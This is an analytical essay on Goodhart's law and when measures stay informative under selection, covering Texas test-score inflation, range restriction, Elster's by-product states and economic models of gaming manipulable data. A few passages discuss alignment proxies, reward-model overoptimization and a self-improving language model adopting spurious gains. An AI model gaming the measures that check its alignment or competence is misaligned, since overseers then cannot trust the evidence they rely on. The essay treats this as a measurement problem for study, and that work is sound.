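# The non-targetability principle: keeping a measure informative under selection

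## What the principle claims and how to test it

According to the non-targetability principle, a measure, such as a test score, keeps its value as evidence only if it has no causal influence on the selection of people, systems or behaviours. Researchers trust the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US federal test given to a sample of pupils in each state, because its results have few consequences. In the 1990s it produced no scores for individual pupils, schools or districts, so no one could fail a year or lose a bonus because of it. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) used NAEP as their benchmark partly for that reason when they examined a high-stakes Texas test in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*

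That test was the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Texan students had to pass it to graduate from high school, and its scores counted in the evaluation of teachers and principals and sometimes affected their pay. Between 1994 and 1998, the reading scores of Texan fourth graders rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on TAAS, depending on the group of pupils. On NAEP, they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour over the same years. If the children's reading had improved by anything like the TAAS amount, their NAEP scores should have risen more. Klein and colleagues did not establish why the gains differed. The two tests may cover different skills. Pupils may also try less hard when nothing is at stake, though effort that was equally low every year would not reduce the gain in scores.

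### The strict claim and two weaker ones

The quality is the property that someone wants to know about. In Texas it was reading ability; for an AI system it might be competence or alignment (pursuing what its developers intend). The measure is the observable result that stands in for the quality. Selection is any process that determines which candidates people keep, release, copy or develop further.

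The strict claim is that a measure stays informative about a quality only if no causal path runs from the measure to selection. "Non-targetability" is not an established term. The worry behind it is old, and most existing work on it goes under the name Goodhart's law.

Taken literally, the strict condition is hard to meet, because people gather evidence in order to act on it, and acting on a measure usually opens a path from the measure to selection. If a legislature reads the Texas comparison and rewrites its testing law, NAEP has influenced which teaching practices survive. Even without such a change, NAEP does not quite meet the condition, because it carries some stakes for states and large districts. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) describes these stakes, under the heading of "public accountability", as lower than those of state tests.

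A weaker version of the principle, the no-shaping version, allows people to use a measure to choose among finished candidates as long as the measure does not affect how anyone produces them. An AI developer could then use an alignment test as a final check but not as a penalty during training. The essay *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* is more permissive, arguing that whether a proxy for alignment does more good in training or held out of it depends on the proxy. If that is right, the no-shaping version is advice about particular measures rather than a general law.

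The small-influence version allows any kind of path as long as the influence is slight, but it is hard to say how slight. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes a toy world with two goods, happiness x and beauty y. The value of the world is x + y, neither good can fall below zero, and limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. Suppose someone maximises happiness alone because beauty is hard to measure. A world that starts at (3, 3) ends near (4.25, 0), and its value falls from 6 to about 4.25. A world that starts at (2, 2) ends at the same point, but its value rises slightly, from 4.

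Neth proves that maximising a proxy eventually leaves things worse than they are today if the proxy omits some good that is currently above its minimum, and any state with that good at its minimum is worse than today's. The second world does not meet this condition. The proof concerns the long run and gives no rate, so a cautious user of a proxy cannot use it to decide when to stop. It also concerns damage to the goal, which is different from damage to the evidence, though both occur at the corner in the example, where measured happiness is at its peak while the total has fallen below 6.

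### Three routes from a measure to selection

A measure can exert selection pressure even if nobody trains anything on it. This can happen in several ways, which differ in the stage at which the measure affects a candidate.

In filtering, someone accepts or rejects finished candidates by their scores. Quality and luck produce a candidate's score, and the score determines whether the candidate stays, so the group that remains differs from the group that applied. Neither the scores nor the selection affects how the candidates were made.

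A candidate's score reflects both luck and the quality being measured. When a developer or training algorithm uses that score to change the recipe, later candidates score higher, whether or not they have more of that quality. The developer or algorithm then uses the new scores in the same way, creating a feedback loop. The same loop occurs when a person glances at a benchmark and tries another idea as when an automatic training procedure makes the changes.

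Anticipation changes the order of events. The measured party expects the score to matter, changes its behaviour, and so changes the score. Jon Elster's remarks on behaviour designed to impress apply here. This process depends on expectations, which can be wrong. People may distort a score that determines nothing because they believe it counts, or leave a decisive score alone because they have never heard of it. The absence of a path to selection therefore does not guarantee that a measure is sound, and the strict claim does not imply otherwise, since it says "only if".

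### What a score can be good for

How much a result should change someone's mind depends on the base rate and the likelihood ratio. The base rate is the share of candidates that have the quality before anyone looks at the measure. *Likelihood ratios*, an article for eye doctors, defines the likelihood ratio as the probability of a test result in a patient with the disorder divided by the probability of the same result in a person without it. According to the article, about 2.5% of people over 40 in south India have the most common form of glaucoma. Suppose a test comes out positive for 80% of those who have it and 8% of those who do not. The likelihood ratio for a positive result is then 10, so a positive result raises the odds of disease from 1:39 to 10:39, and the probability from 2.5% to about 20%.

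Suppose the same numbers describe an entrance test for a rare skill, so candidates have a reason to care about the result. If coaching raises the pass rate of the unskilled from 8% to 40%, the likelihood ratio drops to 2, and a pass implies only about a 5% probability of having the skill. Feedback and anticipation can both weaken a test in this way. A one-off filter cannot, because it leaves the pass rates at 80% for the skilled and 8% for the unskilled. But everyone it selects has passed, so the pass no longer distinguishes among them, and the 20% probability of skill becomes the base rate for the next test.

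*Model-Based ROC Curve*, a paper on predicting patients' risks, uses medical statisticians' terms to distinguish the two properties at issue: calibration, which is how close predicted risks are to true ones, and discrimination, which is how well the predictions sort people with different risks. For measures in general, calibration is whether a given score still implies the quality it used to imply, and discrimination is how well the measure separates better from worse candidates in the group at hand.

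Discrimination depends on both the measure and the group it is applied to. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* shows that the usual index of discrimination can change with the mix of patients, even when the predictors work much as before. In another scenario, a statistical test based on the index missed the difference when the patients were more varied and the predictors weaker. Neither a drop in the index nor a steady value therefore proves whether a measure is still sound.

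### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Neither version gives a mechanism, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four, using a "regulator" who cares about a goal but can only act on a measure of it.

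Regressional Goodhart arises from filtering. Selecting for high scores selects for both high quality and good luck, so the winners turn out worse than their scores suggest. This happens with every inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, nonetheless rates it the easiest variant to overcome, since anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can use Bayes' rule to lower their estimates of the winners' quality by the right amount.

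In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit, so its readings track wind damage in ordinary weather but not in a storm. Filtering alone can cause this failure if the pool already contains extreme cases. Feedback can cause it even when the pool contains only moderate cases, because it generates kinds of candidates that nobody had seen when they checked the measure.

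Causal Goodhart falls under feedback because it requires the regulator to intervene in the system. A planner who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills changes the wind by building them. A teacher who drills general test-taking skill reduces the differences between pupils in a skill that helped them do well on two different tests, so the correlation between the tests is likely to fall. The pupils may still be better off; Manheim and Garrabrant claim only that further effort guided by the scores achieves less.

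Adversarial Goodhart, which corresponds to anticipation, involves a second party with its own aims. In one of their models, the regulator's measure equals the regulator's goal plus an error X. An agent who knows this acts in advance to favour states where a large X coincides with a large payoff for the agent. The regulator then selects high-scoring states, where X tends to be large, and so delivers what the agent wanted. They link this variant to Campbell's law, the social science counterpart of Goodhart's law, under which the pressure to corrupt a social indicator grows with its weight in decisions.

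The variants do not match the routes exactly in several places. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) condenses the variants into selection, causal intervention and adversarial behaviour, which is close to the three routes. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats causal Goodhart as a generalisation of the regressional kind. In its example, a learned scorer favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long, so selecting by its scores yields longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant would not call this causal if the regulator only chose among existing answers. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) derives how far people's reports shift once they know the policy that will evaluate them, and labels the shift causal Goodhart, though its route is anticipation. The routes are more practical here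 because an observer can usually see who did what with a score, while the variant depends on a causal structure that may be in dispute.

Filtering can also turn into feedback through repetition. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) models a language-model system that proposes changes to itself, scores them on a noisy test and adopts the best one if it appears to help. Each round on its own is a filter, but the winner becomes the starting point for the next. Suppose that every proposal actually lowers performance by half a point, but test noise leads the system to adopt one in 40% of rounds. After 50 rounds, the system has adopted 20 changes, each with a measured gain, and its performance on held-out questions, which were not used to choose the changes, is 10 points lower. These figures are illustrative, but they follow the paper's rule that the expected loss per round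 equals the true harm times the chance of adoption. A false gain is more likely with more proposals per round and less likely with a larger test. The rule assumes fresh test questions in every round, and reusing questions changes the dynamics.

### Keeping the top tenth

To see what filtering does when nobody games the measure, suppose quality Q and noise are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the measure be M = Q + noise. Over the whole pool, the correlation between M and Q is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

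Since Q and the noise have the same distribution and add up to M, each accounts on average for half of it, so the expected quality at a given score is M/2. If we keep the top 10% by M, which means everyone above about 1.81, the average score among those kept is 2.48 and their average quality is 1.24. Taking the scores at face value therefore overestimates quality, which is regressional Goodhart. Halving the scores remains calibrated after the cut, because the filter depends only on M and so removing the low scorers doesn't change which candidates have a score of 3. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* makes the corresponding point for jointly normal quantities in general, that each further unit of the proxy still brings the same expected amount of the goal.

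Discrimination weakens among the candidates who pass the cut. The cut shrinks the variance of M from 2 to about 0.34, while the variance of Q around M/2 stays at 0.5. The total variance of Q among these candidates is then about 0.585, and differences in M account for about 0.085 of it, or 14%, compared with half in the full pool. The correlation between M and Q is the square root of that share, about 0.38. If we compare two candidates who passed, the one with the higher score is the better one about three times in five, compared with three times in four in the full pool. With a cut at the top 1%, the correlation falls to about 0.30.

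Psychologists call this range restriction. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* gives the example of Austria, which selects medical students solely by an entrance examination, so every applicant has an exam score but only those admitted have a record as students. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) simulated university admissions and found that admission criteria correlated with later performance most strongly among all applicants and most weakly in the lower half of those admitted. An admissions office that looks only at its own students and concludes that the exam is worthless overlooks that the exam may already have screened out applicants who would have done poorly. The psychologist Cyril Burt called this mistake a "time-honoured fallacy", according to *Correcting the predictive validity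 of a selection test*.

The favourable result for calibration depends on well-behaved noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of hard optimisation depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how often very large errors occur. Under their weak Goodhart's law, further optimisation is useless for the goal, and under the strong one it is harmful. Long tails make the harmful outcome more likely.

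In a crude variant of the example, a scoring fault adds 10 points to one candidate in a thousand, at random. If we keep the top 10%, about one in a hundred survivors is a faulty case. If we keep only the top one in a thousand, nearly every survivor is faulty, and their average quality is about zero. At a score of 10, the old rule predicts a quality of 5, but the actual average is again about zero. Calibration has failed at the top through filtering alone, without anyone intervening or trying to cheat.

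### Two senses of "informative"

State school tests show roughly the reverse of the top-tenth pattern. Reardon and colleagues compared two-year trends on state tests with NAEP trends between 2009 and 2024. The state tests, which carry higher stakes, overstated NAEP trends by about 0.05 standard deviations per two-year period. Yet once the model allows for error in both tests, the two sets of trends correlate at 0.74 to 0.83, so the state results are still a fairly good guide to where pupils gained more and where they gained less.

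NAEP is noisy because it tests a sample. Its estimate of a state's trend had a typical error of 0.045 standard deviations. Raw state trends were far less accurate as estimates of the true NAEP trend, with a typical error of 0.100. But when the researchers pulled the state trends towards the NAEP average, by an amount their model supplied, the typical error fell to 0.037, lower than NAEP's own. Combining the two sources reduced it to 0.028.

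That counts against the strict claim, since a measure with stakes attached outperformed the one without. But the researchers leave the cause of the 0.05 gap open. It may reflect score inflation, or state tests that follow the state's curriculum more closely. The correction also depends on NAEP, because without a low-stakes test to compare with the state tests, nobody could have known how large the correction should be.

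To test the principle, an investigator has to know which route was open and have a second measure of equal quality, with independent errors, that was not used in the selection. If candidates have already been filtered, the investigator also needs data on the whole original pool, or range restriction will look like corruption. A measure that was used for selection and kept its meaning counts against the strict claim that a measure stays informative only if nobody selects on it. A measure that failed even though nobody used it does not refute that claim, but it does show that leaving a measure out of selection is not enough to keep it informative.

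Whether the strict claim holds also depends on what "informative" means. If it means calibrated, the top-tenth example refutes the claim, because the score determined who stayed and M/2 remained exactly right. If it means able to tell the survivors apart, the example supports the claim, but only because any cut on M in that model narrows the range and weakens the correlation, whether or not anyone targets or games the score. Anyone who asserts the strict claim has to say which meaning they intend and, if it is the second, which candidates the measure should tell apart.

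## Elster on behaviour designed to impress

The philosopher Jon Elster studied qualities that people cannot acquire by trying, and impressions that they cannot make by trying. He set out the argument in a 1981 article and revised it as the second chapter of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). It is relevant to the non-targetability principle because it gives a reason why evidence about a person might depend on that person not trying to produce it. Elster's thesis is narrower than the principle, since it applies only to what people do deliberately, but it is also stronger, because he says that anyone who tries to produce one of these qualities or impressions is certain to fail.

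### States that arise only as by-products

Elster (1983), in *States That Are Essentially By-Products*, defines an essential by-product as a state that can come about only through actions undertaken for other ends, because trying to bring it about prevents it. His example is spontaneity, since a person who sets out to be spontaneous has to work out what a spontaneous person would do and then do it, and acting on a plan like that is not spontaneous. An ordinary side effect, such as getting fitter by walking to work to save the bus fare, does not qualify because a person could also pursue it deliberately.

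Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, lists other things that, according to Elster, nobody can will: being natural, believing something, or having no will at all. The last is the clearest example, because willing it requires the very will that must be absent.

The 1981 article adds two social examples. One is a writer who wants posterity to remember him as a diarist of unrivalled sincerity. Elster compares this to wanting to be well known as an anonymous donor to charity. The donor's wish contradicts itself. The diarist's difficulty is less absolute, because he can write only the truth, though he may still choose which truths to record with an admiring reader in mind. Elster calls such efforts "excess of will" and regards them as a form of hubris. He also notices that his argument applies to him too, since anyone who mocks the quest for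 authenticity implicitly claims to be authentic.

Mongin picks out a distinction in the first chapter of *Sour Grapes*, between doing something and bringing something about, that helps to explain what goes wrong. A person who prefers an apple simply takes it, and we needn't add that he does so to produce a sensation in his mouth. A person who seeks a profit chooses the means to a result. Elster's view is that spontaneity and sincerity belong to people who are busy doing things, and vanish when someone tries to bring them about.

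### The two fallacies

Many by-product states are useful or desirable, so people are tempted to pursue them anyway. Elster calls this the moral fallacy of by-products. In his intellectual fallacy, an observer explains such a state by assuming that someone acted in order to produce it, when according to Elster its presence is a sign that nobody did.

He extends the point to politics. An irrational political system may thwart everything its government tries to do, so that the government can take credit only for results it never intended. A historian who explained those results by the government's plans would commit the intellectual fallacy.

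The intellectual fallacy matters for measurement because it makes a state evidence of how it arose. If a person really is spontaneous, an observer may infer that the person was not trying to be. But observers usually see only behaviour, not the state itself, and Elster's argument does not establish that a person who looks spontaneous isn't trying.

### What the observer infers

An anonymous gift is evidence of generosity because people who give for the sake of their reputation have little reason to give in secret. Suppose that one person in ten in a town is generous, meaning that they give without regard to their reputation. Over ten years, 20% of the generous residents and 1% of the others make a large anonymous gift that later comes to light through a clerk's mistake. The likelihood ratio is 20, so when the town learns of such a gift, the odds that the donor is generous rise from 1:9 to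 20:9, and the probability from 10% to 69%. The figures are invented, but secret gifts impress people through the same reasoning. Observers rule out reputation as the motive and conclude that the donor must have had another one.

Now suppose some donors arrange for the secret to leak. Among the residents who are not generous, 14% give "anonymously" and tip off a newspaper. So do 1% of the generous, perhaps because they hope others will follow their example. If the town finds out that a donor arranged the leak, the likelihood ratio for that gift is 1 to 14. The probability that he is generous then falls from 10% to below 1%, which is lower than if he had given nothing. Visible effort to impress therefore does more than cancel the favourable inference, because it reveals a motive that explains the gift without generosity and is more common among people who lack that quality.

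If the leaks look like accidents, the townspeople cannot tell gifts leaked on purpose from gifts discovered by accident. Across both kinds, 21% of the generous and 15% of the others make a gift that comes to light. The true likelihood ratio is therefore 1.4, and the probability that such a giver is generous is about 13%. Townspeople who don't realise that some leaks are deliberate still put it at 69%. A measure can thus be badly miscalibrated even when no single case looks wrong.

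Once the town catches on, it lowers its estimate for every secret donor to 13%, including those the clerk exposed by mistake. Generous people then lose credit because of what others did. The gift has become poor evidence of any donor's generosity, although a given donor's motive may be as pure as before.

### Faking

The successful leaker is a difficulty for Elster, because he set out to be admired and he is admired. Elster himself raises the objection that a person might get the intended effect by faking the non-instrumental behaviour (behaviour that is not a means to anything further) that would normally produce it. The leaker may have wanted to be generous, or he may have wanted the town to think him generous, and his scheme achieved only the second aim. Elster's phrase "certain to fail" is true of the first aim, but it holds for the second only when observers can see the effort.

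A defender of Elster can answer that even a faker depends on Elster's rule, because his gift impresses people only if they believe it was not designed to impress them. He therefore has to keep hiding the design from everyone who might talk. This explains why faking is fragile, but it does not show that faking is rare, and anyone who relies on the measure needs to know how often it happens.

Elster's rule also does not cover every quality that people try to display. Suppose a weightlifter wants to impress a crowd and lifts 200 kilograms. The crowd can see that he is showing off, but the lift is still good evidence of strength because weak people cannot do it. Generosity, sincerity and spontaneity are different because each includes some indifference to what observers think, which an intention to impress contradicts. With strength or skill, the intention weakens the evidence only if there is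 some way to perform well without the ability, such as using hollow weights.

Elster's remarks on art fall between these two kinds of quality. He describes the artist as constantly tempted by bravura and narcissism. A pianist who plays a passage recklessly fast to dazzle the audience proves that she has the technique to do it. But the same performance can be compromised as evidence of her musicianship, because it may not serve the music, and a listener who notices that she wants to dazzle may reasonably think less of her as a musician.

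### Indirect techniques

The other objection Elster takes up concerns a person's effect on himself. Even if nobody can produce these states just by willing them, some technologies might produce them indirectly. For example, trying hard to fall asleep keeps people awake, but a sleeping pill works even though the person took it in order to sleep.

Pascal advised unbelievers who wanted faith to behave as believers do, taking holy water and having masses said, until they believed. This is harder than inducing sleep with a pill, because a man who remembers that he took up a belief for the comfort it would bring has a reason to doubt it. He may have to forget how he came by the belief or find independent grounds for it along the way. The diarist who wants to be sincere is in a similar position. If he writes for so many years that he no longer thinks about readers, his later entries may be sincere,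 but only because he is no longer writing for his original purpose.

Elster calls the objection important and does not deny it outright. Mongin credits his discussion with clarifying the boundary between cases where people can manipulate themselves and cases where they cannot even in principle. Each way of drawing that boundary has a drawback. A defender of the thesis can restrict it to direct attempts, but then the moral fallacy is no longer certain to fail, because a patient person may find an indirect method. Or he can say that any state a technique can reach was never essentially a by-product. Then the thesis cannot be wrong, but nobody can tell which states it covers until every technique has been tried. The restricted version is more useful. On that version, these states resist direct pursuit, and whether an indirect method exists is an open question for each state.

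The detours matter to anyone who relies on a measure, because a successful detour produces the quality being measured. A man might begin giving to charity for the sake of his reputation and, after twenty years, give from habit and concern, without thinking about who is watching. An observer who takes his latest gift as a sign of generosity is right. Aiming at a measure can therefore create the quality as well as fake it. The observer needs to know which of the two it mostly does, and analysing the concept of generosity cannot settle that.

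### What the critics add

Mongin's reservations are about Elster's general method more than this argument, but two of them apply to it. Mongin judges that Elster's wider programme, which was to bring moral psychology into the theory of rational choice, has not yet produced laws, even approximate ones, except in particular cases, and that those results are mostly negative or show only that something exists. The thesis about by-products fits this description because it identifies a way in which effort can defeat itself, but not how often this happens or how much effort it takes.

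Mongin also points out that Elster drops the economist's vocabulary when he discusses by-products. Economists derive a person's choice from an ordering of preferences and a set of available options. Elster speaks instead of reasons, desires and beliefs, and Mongin thinks he had little alternative, because the economist's model leaves out something about these states. For example, a generous resident and a vain one may choose the same gift from the same options for different reasons, and a measure that records only choices will give both the same score.

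The critics also disagree about Elster's attack on functional explanation, which explains social practices by their beneficial effects. This part of his work is close to the intellectual fallacy. In *Jon Elster's Sour Grapes*, a reassessment thirty-five years after the book, Schliesser finds Elster's aesthetics and his treatment of Michel Foucault less compelling than his contribution to rational choice theory. He particularly criticises Elster's case against a certain kind of "consequence explanation". Mongin thinks the attack on functional explanation was, if anything, too cautious. He argues that if a sociologist can show how a benefit feeds back to sustain an institution, that causal loop is the whole explanation, and calling the effect beneficial adds nothing.

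Elster accepts functional explanation in biology because natural selection supplies the feedback loop. An organ can exist because of what it does for reproduction, although no animal designed it. This concession marks the limit of the intellectual fallacy, since even after an observer rules out an intention to produce a trait, selection may still have produced it because of its effects.

### Intention and causal influence

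The obstacle Elster describes is an intention of the person being observed, while the non-targetability principle concerns a causal path from the measure to selection. They are easy to confuse because they often occur together.

Suppose a charitable trust wants to give scholarships to school-leavers who care about other people, and selects them by their hours of voluntary work. This creates a path from measure to selection. Once applicants know the rule, some volunteer in order to win, so they also intend to impress. Both accounts predict that the hours will become weaker evidence of concern for others.

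The trust could separate the two by keeping its rule secret. If no applicant guessed it, the hours would still decide who won, but nobody would volunteer to win the award. Elster's obstacle would be gone, and the hours would stay calibrated, as under any one-off filter, even though the causal path remained.

The diarist is the reverse case. His notebooks may be burned unread, and so never influence whom people choose to remember. Burning them would not make them any more sincere, because he wrote them for posterity.

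A measure can also influence selection when nobody set out to measure anything. Brennan and Pettit (2000), writing about esteem, point out that people can monitor one another without deliberate effort. People often cannot help noticing who behaves well and who behaves badly, and everyone knows this. For example, neighbours may happen to see who clears the snow from a shared path and later recommend that person for a job.

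In an invented example with a causal path but no intention in the thing observed, a gardener wants sweet tomatoes and judges sweetness by a deep red colour. Sweetness depends only on sunlight. Half the plants get enough, and their fruit is always sweet and deep red. One plant in ten carries a gene that turns its fruit deep red even in the shade, where it stays sour. All the sweet plants and 10% of the sour ones therefore have deep red fruit, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. A deep red tomato has a 91% chance of being sweet.

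Each autumn the gardener saves seed from the deep red plants and sows it at random across the plot. Plants with the gene are always deep red, while plants without it are deep red only if they stood in the sun, which is half the time. The odds that a plant carries the gene therefore double every year. After four rounds they have risen from 1:9 to 16:9, so the share of plants with the gene has gone from 10% to 64%. The crop is no sweeter than when the gardener started, but 64% of the sour plants are now deep red as well. The likelihood ratio has dropped to about 1.6, and a deep red tomato has only a 61% chance of being sweet.

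Elster's argument doesn't apply to the tomatoes, because they weren't trying to impress anyone. Skin colour became less informative only through the causal path, which changed how later plants were made. Secrecy, which rescued the scholarship trust, would therefore not help the gardener. The gardener would have to save seed without regard to colour, which would keep the gene in about 10% of plants and leave deep red skin as good a sign of sweetness as it was in the first year.

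## Scoring people on data they can manipulate

The gardener can keep skin colour informative by ignoring it, but then can't use the information. Lenders have the same problem with credit records, and borrowers respond to how lenders use them. If borrowers know that lenders look at how much of their credit limit they use, they can spread their spending over several cards, which improves their records without making them more likely to repay. If lenders ignored the records, borrowers would have no reason to do this, but lenders would know less about their borrowers.

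Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, argue that a decision-maker in this position should rely on the data less than the data seem to justify, and should commit to this before anyone can respond.

### Who moves when, and how agents differ

In their model, an agent (a borrower, a student, the owner of a website) produces observable data, x. A decision-maker uses x to choose an allocation, such as an interest rate or a place in the search results. The agent wants the most favorable allocation. The decision-maker wants the allocation to match the agent's "natural action", the value x would take if nothing depended on it.

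Agents differ in their natural action and in their gaming ability, which is how far they shift x in response to a given incentive. For a website, the natural action is its real relevance to a search, and gaming ability reflects the owner's skill at search engine optimisation or willingness to pay for it.

The decision-maker first announces a rule for turning x into an allocation, and cannot change it afterwards. The agent sees the rule and then chooses x. Frankel and Kartik consider only linear rules, in which the allocation is a weight b times x, plus a constant, so each extra unit of x brings the agent b units of allocation. If the burden of shifting x grows with the square of the shift, the agent shifts x in proportion to b times their gaming ability. This is the anticipation route, and a case of adversarial Goodhart.

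Gaming can destroy information when agents differ in gaming ability and the decision-maker cannot see the differences. A high x may then come from a good agent or from a mediocre one who is good at gaming. If all agents had the same gaming ability, they would all shift x by the same amount, and the decision-maker could subtract it. Information also survives in the classic signalling models that follow Michael Spence's 1973 work, where better agents find it easier to raise x, so x still sorts them perfectly.

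The model builds on Frankel and Kartik's earlier signalling paper, *Muddled Information* (2019), which found that as the stakes rise, agents' actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural actions. That paper concerns what an observer learns. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* adds a decision-maker who wants accurate allocations and can choose how much the data will count.

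### Three weights

Let q be the natural action and g the gaming ability, both measured from their averages so that the constants drop out. Suppose q and g are independent, each with variance 1. Under a rule with weight b, the agent shows x = q + b·g.

Suppose a college gives test scores a weight of 0.68. A student with q = 1 and average gaming ability (g = 0) scores 1. A student with q = 0.32 and g = 1 also scores 1 (0.32 + 0.68), so the college cannot tell them apart. If the test had zero weight, the second student would have scored 0.32.

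The loss is the expected squared difference between b·x and q, which equals (1 − b)² + b⁴. The first term is the error from responding too weakly to real differences between agents, and it shrinks as b rises towards 1. The second term is the error from gaming. It grows quickly because the weight b affects both how much agents game and how much their gaming moves the decision.

| Weight b | Share of the variance in q that x explains | Loss from muddled data | Loss from not using the data fully | Total loss |
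|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | 74% | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

At a weight of 0, agents have no reason to manipulate x, so x equals q. But the decision-maker ignores x and treats everyone as average, which gives a loss of 1.

A decision-maker who expected those clean data to stay clean would choose a weight of 1. Agents would then game heavily, x would explain only half the variance in q, and the loss would again be 1, the same as if the decision-maker ignored the data. If the standard deviation of gaming ability were 2 instead of 1, the loss at a weight of 1 would be 4, which is worse than ignoring the data.

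After such a failure, the decision-maker might collect new data and fit the rule again. The best weight for data produced under a weight of 1 is 0.5. Agents game less under that weight, so the next round of data supports a weight of 0.8, and the one after that 0.61. The weight eventually settles at about 0.68. At this fixed point, the weight is the best one for the data it produces, so a statistician checking the rule against current data would find nothing to correct.

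The decision-maker can nonetheless do better by lowering the weight to 0.59. Lowering it by 0.01 from the fixed point makes agents game a little less, which cuts the loss from muddled data by about 0.006. The weight is now slightly too low for the data, but this adds less than 0.001 to the loss, because small departures from a best fit do little harm. Each further cut brings a smaller net gain, until the net gain reaches zero at 0.59.

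The rule at 0.59 is deliberately miscalibrated. Given how agents behave under it, the best linear estimate of q for someone with x = 1 is 0.74, but the rule gives them 0.59. People with high scores get less than the best estimate from their data, and people with low scores get more. In return, the data distinguish agents better than at the fixed point. Agents also waste less effort on gaming, because its average cost is proportional to b² and falls by about a quarter. The loss in the table excludes that reduction.

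The strict claim describes this example well, because x reveals q perfectly only at a weight of 0 and becomes less informative as the weight increases. But the claim fails as advice to keep the measure out of decisions. A decision-maker who followed it would have perfect data and a loss of 1, while a weight of 0.59 would remove about 70% of that loss.

The model also gives a figure for how slight the influence should be, which the small-influence version of the principle left open. When q and g are uncorrelated, the best weight is always between 79% and 100% of the fixed-point weight. The ratio is near 79% when gaming is severe, though both weights are then close to zero. In the example the ratio is about 86%, so the best weight is smaller than the fixed-point weight but not slight.

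### Why commitment is needed

Once agents have responded to a promised weight of 0.59, the decision-maker could reduce the loss from 0.29 to 0.26 by breaking the promise and using 0.74, because the data are now good enough to justify the higher weight. But if agents expect the switch, they will game more from the start, and the data will no longer justify 0.74. Without a binding promise, agents end up expecting a weight of 0.68, the decision-maker uses that weight, and the loss is 0.32.

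An analyst who refits a credit model every year on the latest records and always adopts the best-fitting weights will undo the underuse without any bad faith. To keep the lower weight, the lender needs a rule that bars the analyst from raising it, even with good evidence that it underrates the data.

Competition also undermines a college's commitment to giving a test less weight. Suppose many colleges use the same test, and students prepare according to how much it counts across all of them. If every college gives the test a weight of 0.68 and one drops to 0.59, students prepare as hard as before. That college's loss rises from 0.32 to 0.33, because it uses equally muddled data less well. If every college is at 0.59, any one of them can gain by moving to 0.74. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat the fixed point as their prediction for a competitive market. They suggest that more competition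 among colleges may make admissions less accurate, and that the remedy would be government intervention or collusion.

A large search engine is in a stronger position because website owners adapt to its rules specifically. But even a dominant decision-maker controls only its own use of the data. *Muddled Information* adds that showing agents' actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to existing observers. If landlords and employers started checking credit records, borrowers would have more to gain from a good record. The records could then become less reliable for lenders, even if lenders changed nothing.

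### Hiding the ingredients of a score

A lender that cannot commit in advance to how it will use information may still be better off if someone else limits what it sees. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) studies an intermediary that observes several features of a borrower and uses a fixed formula to combine them into one score. Ball's main example is FICO, the company behind the dominant US credit score. The lender sees only the score and can use it however it likes. The intermediary wants the lender's decisions to be accurate.

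If the lender saw every feature, it would give each one the weight that best fits the current data, which would bring back the fixed point. The best formula in Ball's model gives some features less weight than that, to discourage gaming, and others more. It underweights a feature most when gaming ability varies a lot between borrowers, or when the ungamed feature would be a precise guide to quality. The extra weight on other features keeps the score calibrated, or correct on average, unlike the rule at 0.59. The lender can therefore do no better than use the score as given. Even if it knows that the formula underweights credit utilisation, it cannot correct for this without seeing the utilisation figure.

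The method needs at least two features. With only one, a lender can recover the feature from any linear score, so scoring would not help in the three-weight example. Adding random noise to the score does not help either, because agents in the model care only about the average decision they expect. The noise makes decisions less accurate without discouraging gaming.

Hiding the features behind a score helps less than having the lender commit to a decision rule. Ball gives an example with two equally precise features, where gaming ability has twice the standard deviation on the second. Solving his equations gives a loss of 0.3770 when the lender sees both features, 0.3765 when it sees only the best score, and 0.3747 when it can commit to a rule. The score achieves about a quarter of the gain from commitment. Both gains are tiny compared with the loss of 1 from ignoring the data, so most of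 the benefit comes from using the data and allowing for gaming at all.

Ball cites field evidence for that larger benefit. Björkegren and colleagues (2023) estimated a similar model in a field experiment, and the rule they derived from it outperformed one trained without accounting for manipulation. Applied to the example, this result supports moving away from a weight of 1, but it does not test whether 0.59 is better than 0.68.

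Scorers often keep the formula secret instead, as the scholarship trust did. Ball leaves open whether this helps. Secrecy helps if it reduces everyone's reward for gaming equally. But if applicants guess differently about the formula, they will game by different amounts, and unequal gaming is what makes the data less informative.

### When the answer changes

The case for underuse rests on the assumption that the decision-maker places no value on gaming ability. But a college might value it, since a student who prepares well for an admissions test may also prepare well for later exams. Frankel and Kartik consider a decision-maker whose target is a mixture of natural action and gaming ability. If gaming is as hard as in the three-weight example, the advice reverses once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of the target, and the college should then give the test more weight than the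 fixed point. The advice can also reverse if the decision-maker values the effort itself, for example because students learn while preparing.

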